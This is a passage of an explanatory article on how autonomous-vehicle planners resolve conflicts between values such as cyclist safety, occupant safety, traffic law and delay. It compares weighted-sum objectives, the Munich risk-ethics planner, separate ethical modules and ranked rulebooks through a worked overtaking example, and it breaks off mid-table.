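# Keeping Conflicting Moral Values Separate in the Decision Systems of Autonomous Vehicles

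## When do moral values conflict in a driving decision?

The software that steers, brakes and accelerates an autonomous vehicle has to protect people outside the vehicle, protect its occupants, obey traffic law and make progress towards the destination. Most of the time, a single manoeuvre serves all these aims well enough. The aims conflict when no manoeuvre does. In those cases, the designers have already decided, long before the journey, who bears a little more risk and who waits.

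Most planning software handles conflicts between moral values by turning each consideration into a number and adding the numbers up. A smaller body of work, partly engineering and partly philosophy, is aimed at keeping the values separate. Whether that is worth the effort depends on how a vehicle chooses between moves and what kind of conflict can arise when it does.

### From sensor readings to a manoeuvre

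Engineers usually divide the driving software into four stages. Perception turns the raw signals from cameras, radar and laser scanners into a list of objects with positions and speeds. Prediction estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds, often as several possible futures with a probability on each. The planner then chooses the vehicle's own motion for those seconds, and control converts the chosen motion into steering angles and brake pressure. (Some newer systems learn two or more of these stages as one.)

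*Automated Driving Without Ethics* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2023) divides planning into three layers, taken from a 1985 model of human driving: a strategic layer that chooses the route, a tactical layer that deals with nearby traffic, and an operational layer that carries out the manoeuvre. The paper makes the tactical layer responsible for interactions with other road users, and therefore for how the vehicle's actions spread risk among them.

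Many planners work by comparing candidate trajectories, each a path with speeds along it. The software generates a set of them, filters out those that leave the road or hit something, scores the rest and sends the best one to the control system. It repeats this cycle several times a second with new sensor data, so a car that has begun to pull out can still drop back. The score is usually a single number, called the objective, which the planner tries to minimize or maximize. Moral choices enter through what the score counts and what the filter removes, although nothing in the cycle resembles moral deliberation.

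The loop also works with incomplete information. In *The folly of trolleys*, a paper for the Brookings Institution, Roff (2018) notes that sensors have limited range, objects block their view, and the world changes while the system processes data. Roff expects autonomous cars to rely on a partially observable Markov decision process, a model for making a series of choices when the true state of the world is only partly visible. At each step, the software assigns a probability to each possible state of the world and picks the action with the best expected result over time. A planner therefore almost always compares risks rather than known outcomes.

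### Incompatible values and incommensurable values

In *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity*, Rakow, Collenette and colleagues (2025) define a value conflict as a situation in which every available option compromises some relevant value. They count legal, safety and social expectations as values, alongside moral values in the narrower sense. Their method translates values into goals for the vehicle, so a value conflict becomes a set of goals that the vehicle cannot jointly satisfy. The definition covers life-and-death dilemmas, which they consider rare in everyday traffic, and more mundane cases, which they consider common. For instance, when one truck is overtaking another on a motorway, the slower truck may ease off to improve traffic flow, although it has a delivery to make and no rule requires it to slow down.

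Incompatibility and incommensurability are easily confused. Values are *incompatible* in a situation when no available manoeuvre satisfies all of them. This depends on the road conditions at that moment, and the conflict may disappear if the road is two metres wider. Values are *incommensurable* when they have no common unit in which a loss of one can be exchanged for a gain in another. This concerns the values themselves, so if they are incommensurable, they remain so in every driving situation.

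Conflict between values and the lack of a common unit for measuring them can each occur without the other. Two passengers in a shared taxi who both want to be home first have conflicting aims, but both can be measured in minutes. Safety and legality may well lack a common unit, but they don't conflict on a wide, empty road with a broken centre line, where crossing the line is both safe and legal. The decision becomes difficult when values conflict and also lack a common unit, because the vehicle must compromise on at least one of them with no agreed measure of how much.

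Not everyone accepts that the values that conflict in driving are incommensurable, and Roff says only that they *may* be. Transport ministries put a price on a prevented death and on an hour of travel time whenever they decide which junction to rebuild. People who accept those prices will say that money is the common unit. Others will say that the prices are decisions the ministries made rather than measurements. Designers have to choose an objective before this is settled, and anyone who includes both harm and delay in one sets how much delay counts as equal to a given harm, whether they mean to or not.

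### The overtaking example

A car comes up behind a slow cyclist on a two-way road with a solid centre line. Its planner compares three manoeuvres: following the cyclist, squeezing past inside its own lane, or crossing the line to leave the cyclist plenty of room.

| Manoeuvre | Harm to people outside (points) | Harm to occupants (points) | Seconds over the solid line | Seconds of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
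| Follow the cyclist | 2 | 2.5 | 0 | 40 |
| Narrow pass | 6 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Wide pass | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

All twelve numbers are invented to make the conflict easy to see. The harm columns show expected harm in points, which combine how likely an injury is with how bad it would be. Lower numbers are better in every column.

Following scores above zero on harm because a queue builds up behind the car, and a driver in it may hit the car from behind or overtake rashly. The narrow pass is quick and does not cross the solid line, but it puts the cyclist at more risk. In many places it would also break a separate rule on passing distance, which the table leaves out. The wide pass is best for the cyclist, but it exposes the occupants to oncoming traffic and keeps the car over the solid line for four seconds.

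No option is best in every column. The narrow pass is best or tied for best in three of the four columns, but for the cyclist it is six times as bad as the wide pass. Following is not the sole best option in any column, but the narrow pass is worse than following for the cyclist, and the wide pass is worse than following for the occupants and for compliance with the law. Comparing the options column by column therefore rules none of them out, and choosing among them requires some view about how the columns relate to each other.

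### What experts said about a cyclist

In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands presented almost this situation to eighteen people who work on automated vehicles, out of 35 they had approached. Twelve worked in research and six in industry, in fields from motion planning to traffic psychology and law. The text gives seven countries, but the list of participants shows four: seven people from the Netherlands, six from the United States, four from the United Kingdom and one from Israel. Because the team recruited through its own contacts and their referrals, the participants are closer to a group of colleagues than to a representative sample of the profession.

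The interviews began with open questions about what a vehicle should consider when it plans a manoeuvre and which moral aspects matter. The team cut the answers into separate statements and sorted them with the help of a theory called meaningful human control, which holds that an automated system should respond to the reasons of the people whom its behaviour concerns. The sorting produced thirteen categories of reasons:

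- regulatory compliance
- social legitimacy
- environmental responsibility
- fairness and equality
- efficiency and trip optimisation
- user and public acceptance
- adaptation to local culture and norms
- risk minimisation and safety assurance
- management of interaction with humans
- comfort and user experience
- continuous vehicle control
- vigilance and readiness of driver and system
- transitions of control between car and driver

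Five of the thirteen reasons in these open answers (environment, acceptance, continuous control, vigilance and control transitions) come from one expert each, so the list shows the range of reasons better than their weight. It also mixes values with engineering requirements. A clear takeover warning is desirable, but it hardly conflicts with the cyclist's safety in the way that punctuality does.

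The categories conflict even within one person's answers. One expert would let a car match the speed of surrounding traffic when strictly obeying the posted limit adds risk, but wanted cars to obey the law at roundabouts where local drivers ignore it. Another remarked that a vehicle required to avoid all risk might never move.

The researchers then showed a video in which a car is taking a passenger to an important meeting. The car approaches a cyclist riding at half the car's speed on a road with solid double yellow lines. No safe passing zone is in sight, but the opposite lane is empty. The researchers asked what would happen next and why, and some experts also said what *ought* to happen.

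Experts who expected the car to follow the cyclist gave few reasons, mainly the law and avoiding risk. Those who expected or wanted it to overtake gave many more: time, comfort, the frustration of drivers behind, and the unease of a cyclist with a car close behind. Only one participant said outright that the car should follow, the one with a background in automated vehicle law. Several said it should overtake even if it had to cross the double line. Experts on both sides cited safety. One meant avoiding a risky manoeuvre, while another meant not holding up traffic, because disrupted traffic creates its own risks.

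Suryana and colleagues derive three guidelines from this. Safety always has priority. Where following the law strictly conflicts with comfort, efficiency or the environment, the car should be pragmatic, provided it fully maintains safety. Obeying the law remains the default, and departures need a justification and limits.

The interviews support that ordering less firmly than the guidelines suggest. The interviewers asked for predictions about the video, so the other seventeen experts cannot be counted as favoring overtaking just because they did not say that the car should follow. Five of the eighteen described the human taking the wheel to get past, which is evidence about drivers more than about how to program a car. The paper also reports that the experts presented their reasons for overtaking as equally important, but later reports that a clear order of priority emerged. "Safety first"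 does not settle the overtaking example, because it does not specify whose safety comes first. The wide pass is the safest of the three for people outside the car and the most dangerous for those inside.

The interviews do show that an ordinary overtake involves many values at once, and that informed people disagree about which action even the most widely shared of these values supports. A later part of the questionnaire showed the experts the same three manoeuvres as in the table, each with a note of whom it neglects: the passenger if the car stays behind, the cyclist if it passes within its lane, and the road authority if it uses the opposite lane. Suryana and colleagues leave the experts' rankings for future work.

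### The objection that cars need no moral reasoning

Many engineers regard this discussion as a distraction. They equate it with the trolley problem, a philosophers' story in which a runaway tram will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it to a track where it will kill one. In the driving version, a car must hit either a child or a wall. These engineers answer that a well-designed car does not get into that position. Techdirt's *Engineers Say If Automated Cars Experience 'The Trolley Problem,' They've Already Screwed Up* (2016) reports the view of Andrew Chatham, an engineer at Alphabet's X division, that its cars had met nothing close to the dilemma in millions of automated miles. In Caradisiac's *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* (2026), David Twohig, a former director at the driverless-taxi company Waymo, similarly says that journalists and philosophers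 discuss the problem but engineers do not, because engineers design the car to stay out of such situations and never to react too late.

That statement describes the design's goal but doesn't prove that the design always achieves it. *Disarming the Trolley Problem* gives a more careful version, treating morally hard situations like any other hazard in a safety-critical product. It proposes that the car estimate how well it could cope with a surprise and adapt its driving to keep the probability of ending up in such a situation acceptably low.

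If prevention fails, Volvo has said that its self-driving cars would brake. Trent Victor, a crash-avoidance specialist at the company, says in IBTimes UK's *Self-driving cars to affect UK motor insurance industry, warns Volvo chief* that so little time would remain that the car could only brake in a straight line. Håkan Samuelsson, then chief executive, said at the Geneva motor show in 2017 that the car would also steer aside if there was empty space beside it, and otherwise keep braking, according to CarAdvice's *Volvo autonomous cars 'won't make moral decisions' for occupants*.

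Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem Using Risk Theory*, supports this answer with physics. If an obstacle is within the car's stopping distance, the car can miss it only by swerving sharply for its speed, and doing so while braking can exceed the tyres' grip. The dilemma assumes a place so crowded that every path ends in a collision, and there a car out of control is far more dangerous than one making a controlled stop. The car would need more detailed information about its surroundings than it can realistically have to know that a particular swerve was worth the risk. Davnall limits this claim to single-vehicle cases because other vehicles add complications.

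Roff objects to the trolley problem on different grounds. It involves a moral agent who makes a single choice and knows what will follow, whereas a car is not a moral agent and makes a long sequence of choices based on probabilities. Training could not supply the missing judgement, because someone would first have to decide which answer was right and then put the car through the case hundreds or thousands of times. Roff thinks the serious questions are which objectives engineers choose and how the vehicles will affect cities and people who cannot afford to use them.

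Evans and colleagues state the objection most thoroughly. They argue that a computer manipulates symbols without understanding them, and that a value such as dignity cannot be computed. Machines therefore make no ethical decisions, in their view, though what machines do can matter ethically to us. They imagine a coffee machine that gives free cups to young men and never to old women. It has no concept of sex or age, but people would still rightly object to the pattern. Their remedy is for designers to restrict what the machine can do. They see no competing claims to arbitrate in regular driving, since "the claims to safety of all road users are jointly satisfiable". Claims compete only in abnormal conditions, such as an unavoidable collision or a risky manoeuvre that sets the passenger's safety against someone else's.

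### Routine risk

Even if the engineers are right about crashes, "brake" does not resolve the overtaking example, where nobody is about to die and slowing down to follow the cyclist is one of the three options being compared. The options differ in how they divide a small amount of risk, some delay and a breach of the law among several people.

Evans and colleagues' view that regular driving can satisfy everyone's claims at once holds if a claim to safety is a claim not to be hit, since all three manoeuvres will normally avoid a collision. It fails if people also have a claim to low risk, because risk comes in degrees, and here the manoeuvre that lowers it most for the cyclist raises it most for the passengers. Their own design seems to balance such claims. The score that their planner maximises includes a term for how close the car comes to each other road user, multiplied by a weight for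 the strength of that person's claim relative to the passengers'. A stronger claim makes the car slow down or leave more room. They intend the weight to apply "in all driving situations, normal or in a collision", which is hard to reconcile with the idea that regular driving leaves nothing to balance.

Such small differences matter because a fleet repeats them many times. Suppose that a tighter pass raises the chance of hitting the cyclist by one in a million. No passenger would notice that in a lifetime of commuting, but a fleet that overtakes cyclists fifty million times a year would hit fifty more of them. The same applies to a car's position within its lane. A car travelling between a lorry and a small hatchback can reduce the total expected harm by edging away from the lorry, but this shifts some of the risk to the people in the hatchback, who have not agreed to it.

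The objectors' own proposals also contain moral choices. Steering only into empty space rests on the respectable moral principle that a car may not endanger a bystander to spare whoever is in its path. Someone must also decide what probability counts as "acceptably low". Davnall argues that questions about risk are moral questions from the start, and that designers, unlike a driver in an emergency, have all the time they need to decide which values to build into the car. Roff notes that when a system's objectives conflict, the engineer must prioritise some of them or trade them off, and that the choice of mathematics favours some kinds of behaviour over others.

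This evidence shows only that routine settings favour some people over others and that somebody chose those settings. It does not show that a car must reason about morality while it drives, because a designer could fix a minimum passing distance in advance and the planner would apply it. It also does not show that values should stay separate, since a planner that uses a single score also distributes risk among people. There is little evidence of how large the effects are. Suryana and colleagues collected judgements and Evans and colleagues wrote equations, but neither group counted the injuries that a different passing distance would prevent.

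### Where a conflict can be settled

The dispute about moral reasoning in the car thus becomes a question of where the conflict is settled, and there are four broad possibilities. Designers can give each column of the table a weight in the planner's objective, so that the planner chooses the manoeuvre with the lowest total. They can rank the values, and if harm to people outside the car comes first, the planner chooses the wide pass whatever the delay. They can turn one of the values into a constraint, such as a flat ban on crossing the line, which rules out the wide pass before any comparison starts. Or they can use several software modules, say one that assesses manoeuvres for their effect on the cyclist and another for their effect on the passengers, with an arbiter that combines the assessments to select a single manoeuvre.

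The last place to address a conflict is outside the vehicle, where a fleet operator might give different cars different priorities or a legislature might change what the car is free to do. One expert in the Suryana interviews expected the car to go past the cyclist because, the expert said, British law already lets drivers overtake a cyclist travelling below 10 mph. Under such a rule, the four seconds over the line would no longer count against the wide pass, and the planner would have one fewer conflict to resolve.

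## Why not add the values up in one objective?

A planner that adds values up computes, for each candidate trajectory u,

J(u) = w₁x₁(u) + w₂x₂(u) + … + wₙxₙ(u)

Each x is a score on one consideration, such as expected harm or seconds of delay, and each w is a fixed positive weight. The planner executes the trajectory with the lowest J. Engineers have good reasons to like this method, and anyone who proposes a more complicated one should show where the weighted sum goes wrong.

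### The case for adding

A weighted sum always returns an answer, because any finite list of numbers has a smallest one, and if two trajectories tie, either will do. It is also fast. Four columns and a thousand candidates require four thousand multiplications, a negligible load for a car's computer. With positive weights, it never selects a trajectory if another is at least as good in every column and better in one, because the better trajectory has a lower total.

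The weights also make the exchange rates between the values explicit, so a regulator can read them and demand different ones. For example, if a point of harm has weight 1 and a second of delay has weight 0.1, the car will accept up to ten seconds of delay to avoid a point of harm.

In the overtaking example, three plausible sets of weights give three different manoeuvres (lowest total in bold):

| Weights: harm outside, harm to occupants, line, delay | Follow | Narrow pass | Wide pass |
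|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 0.1 | 8.5 | **7.2** | 8.5 |
| 1, 1, 0.5, 0.1 | 8.5 | 7.2 | **6.5** |
| 1, 1, 1, 0.05 | **6.5** | 7.1 | 8.25 |

With the weights in the top row, the car takes the narrow pass, even though harm to the cyclist counts in full. This saves 38 seconds compared with following, which is worth 3.8 points at 0.1 per second. That almost offsets the four extra points of harm to people outside the car, and the lower risk to the occupants makes up the difference. The car switches to the wide pass if the weight on the solid line falls below 0.675, and to following if the weight on delay falls below about 0.066, so halving either weight alone changes the result. The car would also follow the cyclist if someone started recording delay in minutes without changing the weight.

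When considerations nearly balance, a small change in their importance should tip the decision, so this sensitivity is not in itself a defect. But nobody has a measurement that shows whether the line weight should be 0.5 or 1, and the cyclist's risk depends on which one the designer chooses.

### The argument from utility theory

Economists have a deeper reason to expect a single number. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem about choices between gambles, meaning options whose outcomes have known probabilities. It has four conditions:

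- Completeness: of any two gambles, the chooser prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if A is better than B, then a gamble that gives A with some probability, and otherwise a third outcome, is better than the same gamble with B in place of A.

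Anyone who meets all four conditions chooses as if maximising the average of one number, called utility, which is fixed except for its zero point and unit. Since a planner almost always compares risks, the theorem seems to apply directly. A car that chooses consistently in this sense has a single objective, even if its designer says it doesn't add values up.

The theorem proves less than that retort implies, because the utility it assigns to each whole outcome need not be a weighted sum of the columns. For the utility to be such a sum, preferences must also depend only on the probabilities within each column, not on how the columns combine. Someone can violate this condition without being inconsistent, for example by thinking that four seconds over the line matter little on an empty road but a great deal when the occupants are already at risk.

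The four conditions are also open to dispute. A designer might hold that any extra harm is worse than any delay, and so rank arriving on time unharmed above arriving 40 seconds late unharmed, and both above arriving on time injured. Continuity requires some chance of injury small enough to be exactly as bad as the 40-second delay, and this designer denies that such a chance exists. Completeness fails for people who think that some values have no common unit, and that the wide pass is neither better than following, nor worse, nor equally good. The car still has to do something, but a forced choice does not reveal a preference, since a coin toss could have settled it too.

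Finally, the theorem describes a planner's choices, not how its software is built. A planner made of separate modules could satisfy all four conditions, and a utility function would then represent its choices even if no engineer had written one.

### A manoeuvre that no weights can select

A weighted sum never picks a plainly worse manoeuvre, but there are some manoeuvres it cannot pick under any weights, even though no other manoeuvre is plainly better.

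Take only the two harm columns, and suppose that following cost the occupants 2.7 points instead of 2.5. The options, as harm outside and harm to occupants, are then following (2, 2.7), the narrow pass (6, 1) and the wide pass (1, 3). Neither pass is at least as good as following on both harms, so following remains a reasonable compromise. Let a be the weight on harm outside and b the weight on harm to occupants, both positive. For following to score no worse than the wide pass,

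2a + 2.7b ≤ a + 3b, which means a ≤ 0.3b.

For following to score no worse than the narrow pass,

2a + 2.7b ≤ 6a + b, which means a ≥ 0.425b.

No positive weights satisfy both conditions, so the planner never follows, however long the designer spends tuning.

The reason is visible on a graph with harm outside on the horizontal axis and harm to occupants on the vertical axis. At 2 points of harm outside, a straight line joining the two passes is at 2.6, and following, at 2.7, lies just above it. Options with the same weighted total also lie on a straight line. As the planner lowers that line towards zero, the last point it touches is always one of the passes. With the original 2.5, following lies below the line joining the passes, and any a between 0.375b and 0.5b selects it. Engineers call the set of unbeaten options the Pareto front, and they call the front non-convex when an option on it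 lies above a line joining two others, as following does at 2.7.

A car that chose at random between the wide pass (80% of the time) and the narrow pass (20%) would average 2 points of harm to people outside the car and 2.6 to the occupants, which is better than following. A defender of the sum can therefore argue that no option in the dent is worth choosing. That is correct if only the averages matter, but each cyclist meets the car once, and one in five would get the narrow pass, with its 6 points of harm, because of a random number.

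A simpler answer is to keep the single number but change the formula. A planner that minimises the *larger* of the two harms scores following at 2.7, the wide pass at 3 and the narrow pass at 6, so it chooses to follow. The geometric limit is therefore an objection to adding harms in proportion, not to having one objective.

### The Munich planner and the ethics of risk

The most developed single-score design uses that freedom. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023) starts from the ethics of risk, which replaces the question of who should live or die with that of how much risk a car may impose on whom.

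For every candidate trajectory and every road user, their planner multiplies the probability of a collision by the harm the collision would do. A neural network predicts where other people will go, with a bell-shaped spread around the likeliest path, and the planner derives the collision probability from that. Harm runs from 0 to 1. The team estimated it from US crash records, using the chance of a serious injury as the yardstick, with separate models for people in vehicles and for unprotected people such as pedestrians and cyclists. Its main input is the change in speed that party A suffers when A and B collide:

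Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

Here m is mass, v is speed and α is the collision angle. The square root is the speed at which the two parties approach each other, and the fraction assigns most of it to the lighter one. If a 1,500 kg car hits a cyclist who weighs 90 kg including the bicycle, the cyclist's velocity changes by 94% of that speed and the car's by 6%. An S-shaped curve, adjusted for where the impact lands, converts Δv into harm. The model leaves out age, sex and damage to property. A person's risk from a trajectory is the maximum of probability times harm along it.

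The planner then sorts the trajectories into four levels: physically impossible, leading to a collision, above a maximum acceptable risk, and valid. It considers only the best level that contains any trajectories. Among valid trajectories, it minimises the sum of risk, comfort and mobility costs; if there are none, it considers only risk. In the paper's own illustration, overtaking some cyclists exceeds this risk cap, so the car stays behind them. Because the cap applies before any weights, the design is not a pure weighted sum. In the overtaking example, a cap of five points on the harm to either group would remove the narrow pass. Following and the wide pass would then tie at 8.5 under the weights in the top row of the table.

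As Geisslinger and colleagues define it, the risk cost combines four principles:

J_Risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R

- J_B is the average risk over all road users, a utilitarian measure that they call the Bayes principle.
- J_E is the average difference in risk between pairs of road users, so that the planner prefers equal risks.
- J_M is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however improbable, raised to a power γ of at least 1 to shrink it. They take this maximin principle from the philosopher John Rawls.
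- J_R multiplies each person's risk by that person's share of responsibility for it, for instance for breaking a traffic rule, and adds up the results. The planner subtracts it, so a responsible person's risk counts for less.

The equality term lets the planner choose following, the manoeuvre in the dent. If the two groups are treated as two road users and the average and equality terms each have a weight of 1, the total to be minimised is 2.35 + 0.7 = 3.05 for following, 2 + 2 = 4 for the wide pass and 3.5 + 5 = 8.5 for the narrow pass.

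The same term can make the objective favor a plainly worse option, which the plain sum never does. Suppose a sloppier wide pass raises the harm to people outside from 1 to 2 and leaves the harm to the occupants at 3. This is worse for the cyclist and better for nobody, but its total is 2.5 + 1 = 3.5, compared with 4 for the careful version, and the objective favors the lower total. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality. The maximin term does not prevent it unless the worst possible harm changes too.

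The responsibility term has a similar problem. Geisslinger and colleagues intend that the car should never seek to raise a responsible person's risk for no benefit. But their formula divides the average-risk term by the number of road users but not the responsibility term. With five road users and a responsibility share of 0.3, the two terms together give that person's risk a weight of 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, so raising that risk lowers the combined cost. This may be a slip in the printed formula that the code does not share, but it is still awkward for a sum whose advantage is that anyone can read it.

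### What the simulations found

The Munich team compared three planners in about 2,000 simulated traffic scenes, some recorded and some constructed to be dangerous. One planner used the ethical cost with its principles weighted equally, a "selfish" one minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard one ignored risk. The team left responsibility out because the simulated road users do not react to the car. Most risks were near zero under all three planners, so the team looked at the hundred highest values for each group.

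The ethical planner imposed clearly lower risks on other road users than the selfish one, especially on pedestrians and cyclists, while the car's own risk stayed similar. In the simulated crashes, however, the total harm to pedestrians and cyclists was about the same under both planners, which Geisslinger and colleagues attribute to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of accidents. The ethical planner therefore reduced the risks it was designed to reduce, as estimated by its own model, but the simulations don't show that it would injure fewer cyclists.

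Equal weights also don't guarantee that the principles have equal influence. If a collision has a probability of one in a thousand and a harm of 0.5, the risk is 0.0005. The maximin term ignores the probability, so it is 0.5 at γ = 1 and matches the risk only when γ is about 11. The balance between the principles therefore depends on the exponent γ as much as on the weights.

In *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger (2024) later derived weights from a survey called the Ethical Vehicle Experiment. Each answer gives an inequality that the weights must satisfy, so the answers narrow down which weights fit people's choices. In the overtaking example, someone who would rather follow than make the narrow pass, and who accepts a weight of 1 on both harms, has in effect set the delay weight below 0.066.

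Most of the computing time goes to estimating the risks, not adding the values. Evaluating all scenarios takes about 48 hours on ten parallel threads with a graphics processor, according to the published code's instructions as reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. For 2,000 scenes, that is roughly a quarter of an hour per scene on one thread. This is research code, and any design that compares risks would need similar estimates, so the running time is not an argument against adding the values in particular.

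### Later single-score planners

Later work has mostly revised the Munich planner's treatment of risk and kept its single score. As Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) summarise it in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) objected in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* that the planner takes some ethical principles out of context and that the principles can oppose each other in certain scenarios. The principles do conflict, but a sum of several terms is meant to handle such conflicts.

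Tolksdorf and colleagues object that the Munich planner estimates risk only from the car's point of view. A driver who has not seen the car in the blind spot faces a different risk from the one the car computes. Tolksdorf and colleagues also object that the planner ignores differences in how badly a crash would hurt each side. The first objection holds, but the second seems unfair, because the Munich harm model gives the lighter party the larger change in speed.

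Their planner uses model predictive control: it repeatedly optimises a short future trajectory, executes the first step and plans again. Its objective adds a risk cost to costs for deviating from the reference path and speed, for lane position and for abrupt control. The risk cost can cover the car's own risk, the risk to others, or the average of the two. The team ran 683 simulated scenes, 547 of them at T-junctions. Compared with a car that minimised only its own risk, the car that minimised the average lowered the risk cost to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3% and raised its own by 7.5% to 8.7%. It was only slightly slower, covering 51.7 to 52.0 metres on average at the T-junctions, against 52.3 for the car that minimised only its own risk. Minimising only the risk to others performed worst overall, because it put the car at considerable risk without consistently making others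 much safer.

These percentages, like the Munich results, come from the planner's own risk model. The researchers also set by hand how uncertain other road users were about the car, and those road users did not react to it.

Other planners follow the same pattern. *Learning to Drive Ethically* (2025) describes a system that learns by trial and error to reduce a combined measure of collision probability and severity of harm. *An Ethical Behavioral Decision Algorithm Awaring of VRUs for Autonomous Vehicle Trajectory* (VRUs are vulnerable road users, such as cyclists) combines principles much like the Munich ones and reports a 90.6% fall in average risk in typical scenarios. It also reports that changing the weights can significantly alter how the car drives, as in the overtaking example.

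### Task and ethics in one number

Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein (2021) make the most direct case against a single objective in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*. They argue that an objective representing both a task and an ethical theory implicitly blends the two and converts between things that have no common unit. They add that small changes to an objective can have large and unpredictable effects on behaviour. They propose keeping the task in the objective and making the ethics a separate requirement on the plan.

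In one study, seven experts in planning and robotics, none trained in ethics, each had to make a simulated car obey the same rules in two ways, by writing a separate ethical module and by editing the car's objective. The rules banned driving fast in heavy pedestrian traffic. They allowed driving fast in light traffic, or at normal speed in heavy traffic, at most once per trip on average. With the separate module, every plan obeyed the rules and was as quick as they allowed. When the experts edited the objective instead, most plans either broke the rules or were needlessly slow. Writing the module took 24 minutes on average, and editing the objective took 45.

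The study had only seven participants, and its task suited the module. "At most once per trip" is a limit on a total, which the module expresses directly with a tolerance setting. An objective scores one step at a time, so the experts had to find penalties that made one violation worthwhile but not a second. The study is decent evidence that people make mistakes when they translate limits into weights, but it isn't evidence that the values lack a common unit. The module itself adds up penalties for neglecting different duties and compares the total with the tolerance, so it separates ethics from the task but doesn't separate the ethical values from one another.

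Blending can be explicit. The Munich planner calculates risk, comfort and mobility separately before it adds them, so an engineer could log all three for every trajectory.

Defenders of the sum reply that ranking values doesn't avoid exchange rates either. A car that puts harm to people outside first will accept any delay, and any risk to its occupants, for the smallest reduction in that harm, so its exchange rate is infinite. A flat ban on crossing the line also implies an exchange rate, since it treats one second over the line as worse than whatever harm the remaining manoeuvres do. Every actual choice puts some limit on the rates. Preferring the wide pass to following implies that one point of harm outside and 35 seconds of delay are together worse than half a point of harm to the occupants and four seconds over the line.

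This reply works against anyone who thinks that keeping values separate avoids the trade-off. A person who ranks safety first should be ready to defend an hour's delay to avoid a hundredth of a point of harm, and most people would not defend it. But no weighted sum with finite weights reproduces a ranking for every possible score, although large enough weights can imitate one while the scores stay within known bounds and differ by some minimum amount. A ranking also needs less information. If harm to people outside the car ranks first, the car takes the wide pass whether a second over the line is worth half a point or a whole one, so the designer doesn't have to choose between two numbers that nobody can measure.

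Weights do make the exchange rates explicit, which is useful, but they do not make the car's driving easy to predict. A cyclists' association that read the weights 1, 1, 1 and 0.1 would know exactly how the car trades harm against delay. It would still have to work out the totals for an actual road to learn that the car would squeeze past its members.

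## Can the values be ranked instead of weighed?

With a ranking that puts people outside the car first, the cyclists' association would not have to deal with these totals. Several recent papers build on a ranking scheme from nuTonomy, a self-driving car company that belonged to the car-parts supplier Aptiv. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe a rulebook, which is a set of rules with violation scores and a priority order that may leave some pairs unranked.

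### Rules as scores

A rule in this scheme is a function that gives every outcome a score of zero or more. Zero means full compliance, and a higher score means a worse violation. An outcome includes how everyone in the scene moves, because whether the car leaves a cyclist enough room depends on how both of them move. Rules can come from traffic law, but they can also cover comfort or journey time, and developers can learn a score from driving data.

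The choice of score matters most when the car has to break the rule. Censi and colleagues give the example of a speed limit of 45 km/h. If the score is 0 below the limit and 1 above it, a second at 46 km/h counts the same as ten minutes at 90, so when a car must exceed the limit, the score doesn't favor a small breach over a large one. They recommend scoring the time spent above the limit, or that time multiplied by the excess speed. For a collision with a person, they suggest scoring the kinetic energy that the body absorbs, so that the car still brakes when it can't avoid hitting someone.

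The planner compares scores only within the same rule, so different rules can use different units. Recording delay in minutes instead of seconds could change which option has the best weighted sum, but it doesn't affect this planner's choice.

A rulebook also cannot forbid any outcome. Censi and colleagues designed it this way because a planner that deletes every trajectory that breaks a rule may have none left while the car is still moving. The car instead compares all outcomes, however bad, and chooses the least bad one. If "do not hit people" is the top rule, the car chooses the trajectory with the lowest collision score, even if that score is high.

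### How ranked rules rank outcomes

The priority order on the rules is a *preorder*, which means that every rule is at least as important as itself, and that if A is at least as important as B, and B at least as important as C, then A is at least as important as C. One rule can outrank another, two rules can have equal rank, or two rules can be unranked relative to each other. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) gives an example of each. Avoiding collisions outranks using turn signals correctly, staying on the drivable area has the same rank as respecting the lane direction, and the safety of property and the safety of animals are unranked relative to each other.

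The priority order then produces an order on outcomes. Write r(x) for the score of outcome x on rule r. The definition is:

x is at least as good as y if, for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), there is a higher-ranked rule r′ with r′(x) < r′(y).

Only a better score on a more important rule can make up for a worse score. Outcome x is *strictly* better than y if x is at least as good as y and y is not at least as good as x. Two outcomes tie only if they have the same score on every rule. If neither is at least as good as the other, they are incomparable.

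Censi and colleagues prove that this relation on outcomes is a preorder, so it cannot rank x above y, y above z and z above x. Each loss must be offset by a gain on a higher rule, and the proof traces these gains upwards. Because the number of rules is finite, the process ends at a rule that decides the comparison.

If the rules are ranked in a single list with no ties, the definition reduces to lexicographic order. The better outcome is the one that scores better on the highest-ranked rule where x and y differ, just as the first differing letter determines the order of two words in a dictionary. The better outcome's gain on that rule makes up for any losses on lower rules. The other outcome's loss there can't be made up, because x and y score equally on every higher rule.

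### An obstacle in the lane

In the paper's main example, a car approaching an obstacle has four candidate trajectories. A score of 1 means the trajectory breaks the rule.

| Trajectory | Blocked by obstacle | Crosses lane boundary | Too close to obstacle | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a: stay behind the obstacle | 1 | 0 | 1 | shortest |
| b: pass within the lane | 0 | 0 | 1 | second shortest |
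| c: pass across the boundary | 0 | 1 | 0 | third shortest |
| d: as c, with a longer detour | 0 | 1 | 0 | longest |

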